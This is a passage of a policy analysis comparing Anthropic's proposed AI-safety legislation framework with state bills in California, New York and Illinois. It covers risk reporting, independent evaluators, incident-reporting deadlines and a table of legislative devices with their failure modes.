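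Anthropic's proposals would give such investigators more information. Anthropic (2026) asked in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, for a public report on each large developer's overall risks at least every six months, and more often if progress speeds up. Within six months of a law's passage, developers would have to engage an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models and uncensored reports. The evaluator would publish its own opinion of the risks, including any disagreement with the company. Illinois requires much less of its auditors and gives companies about eighteen months after the law is signed.

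Anthropic admits that there is no mature industry of independent evaluators yet. It proposes imposing the duty early and developing the evaluators at the same time, with government funding, standards and perhaps licences. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, an agency could rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random. Anthropic also tries to make the law easy to correct. Under its framework, an agency would review at least once a year which companies the law covers, and legislators could begin with mild enforcement and strengthen it later.

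Anthropic has an interest in how such a law turns out. As with SB 53, the publishing duties would require less new work from it than from a competitor that has been doing less, and some details favour developers. Anthropic would give them 15 days to report an incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. Its definition of an incident has the same gap as the Illinois one, since a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. Under that definition, Anthropic might not have had to report the three breaches it disclosed in July.

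Other parts of Anthropic's proposals are harder to explain by self-interest. Anthropic recommends a computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the one in SB 315, and would let evaluators publish criticism of the companies they examine. It also opposes federal pre-emption unless Congress passes a law at least as strict as these proposals, although a company operating nationwide would find a single set of rules more convenient.

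### Which fault each device corrects

The five devices correct different faults, so which one legislators choose depends on whether they worry most about limited evidence, haste or fading attention.

| Device | Fault it mainly corrects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Thin evidence | Narrow definitions leave out the incidents that matter |
| If-then rules | Thin evidence | Tests miss the capability, or the company rewrites the rule |
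| Sunset and review clauses | Haste | Industry blocks renewal, or legislators ignore the review |
| Standards set by an agency | Thin evidence, and haste in the details | The standards arrive late |
| Bills kept ready | Haste | The incident differs from the one the drafters expected |

None of these mechanisms is mainly a remedy for fading public attention, and an ordinary sunset clause makes the problem worse, but some versions still help. An if-then rule already in a statute will apply even if voters have lost interest by the time a model reaches the threshold. A power that renews automatically stays in force even when the legislature is distracted. With a fixed start date, opponents who want a delay must at least win a public vote, as they did in Brussels and Denver.
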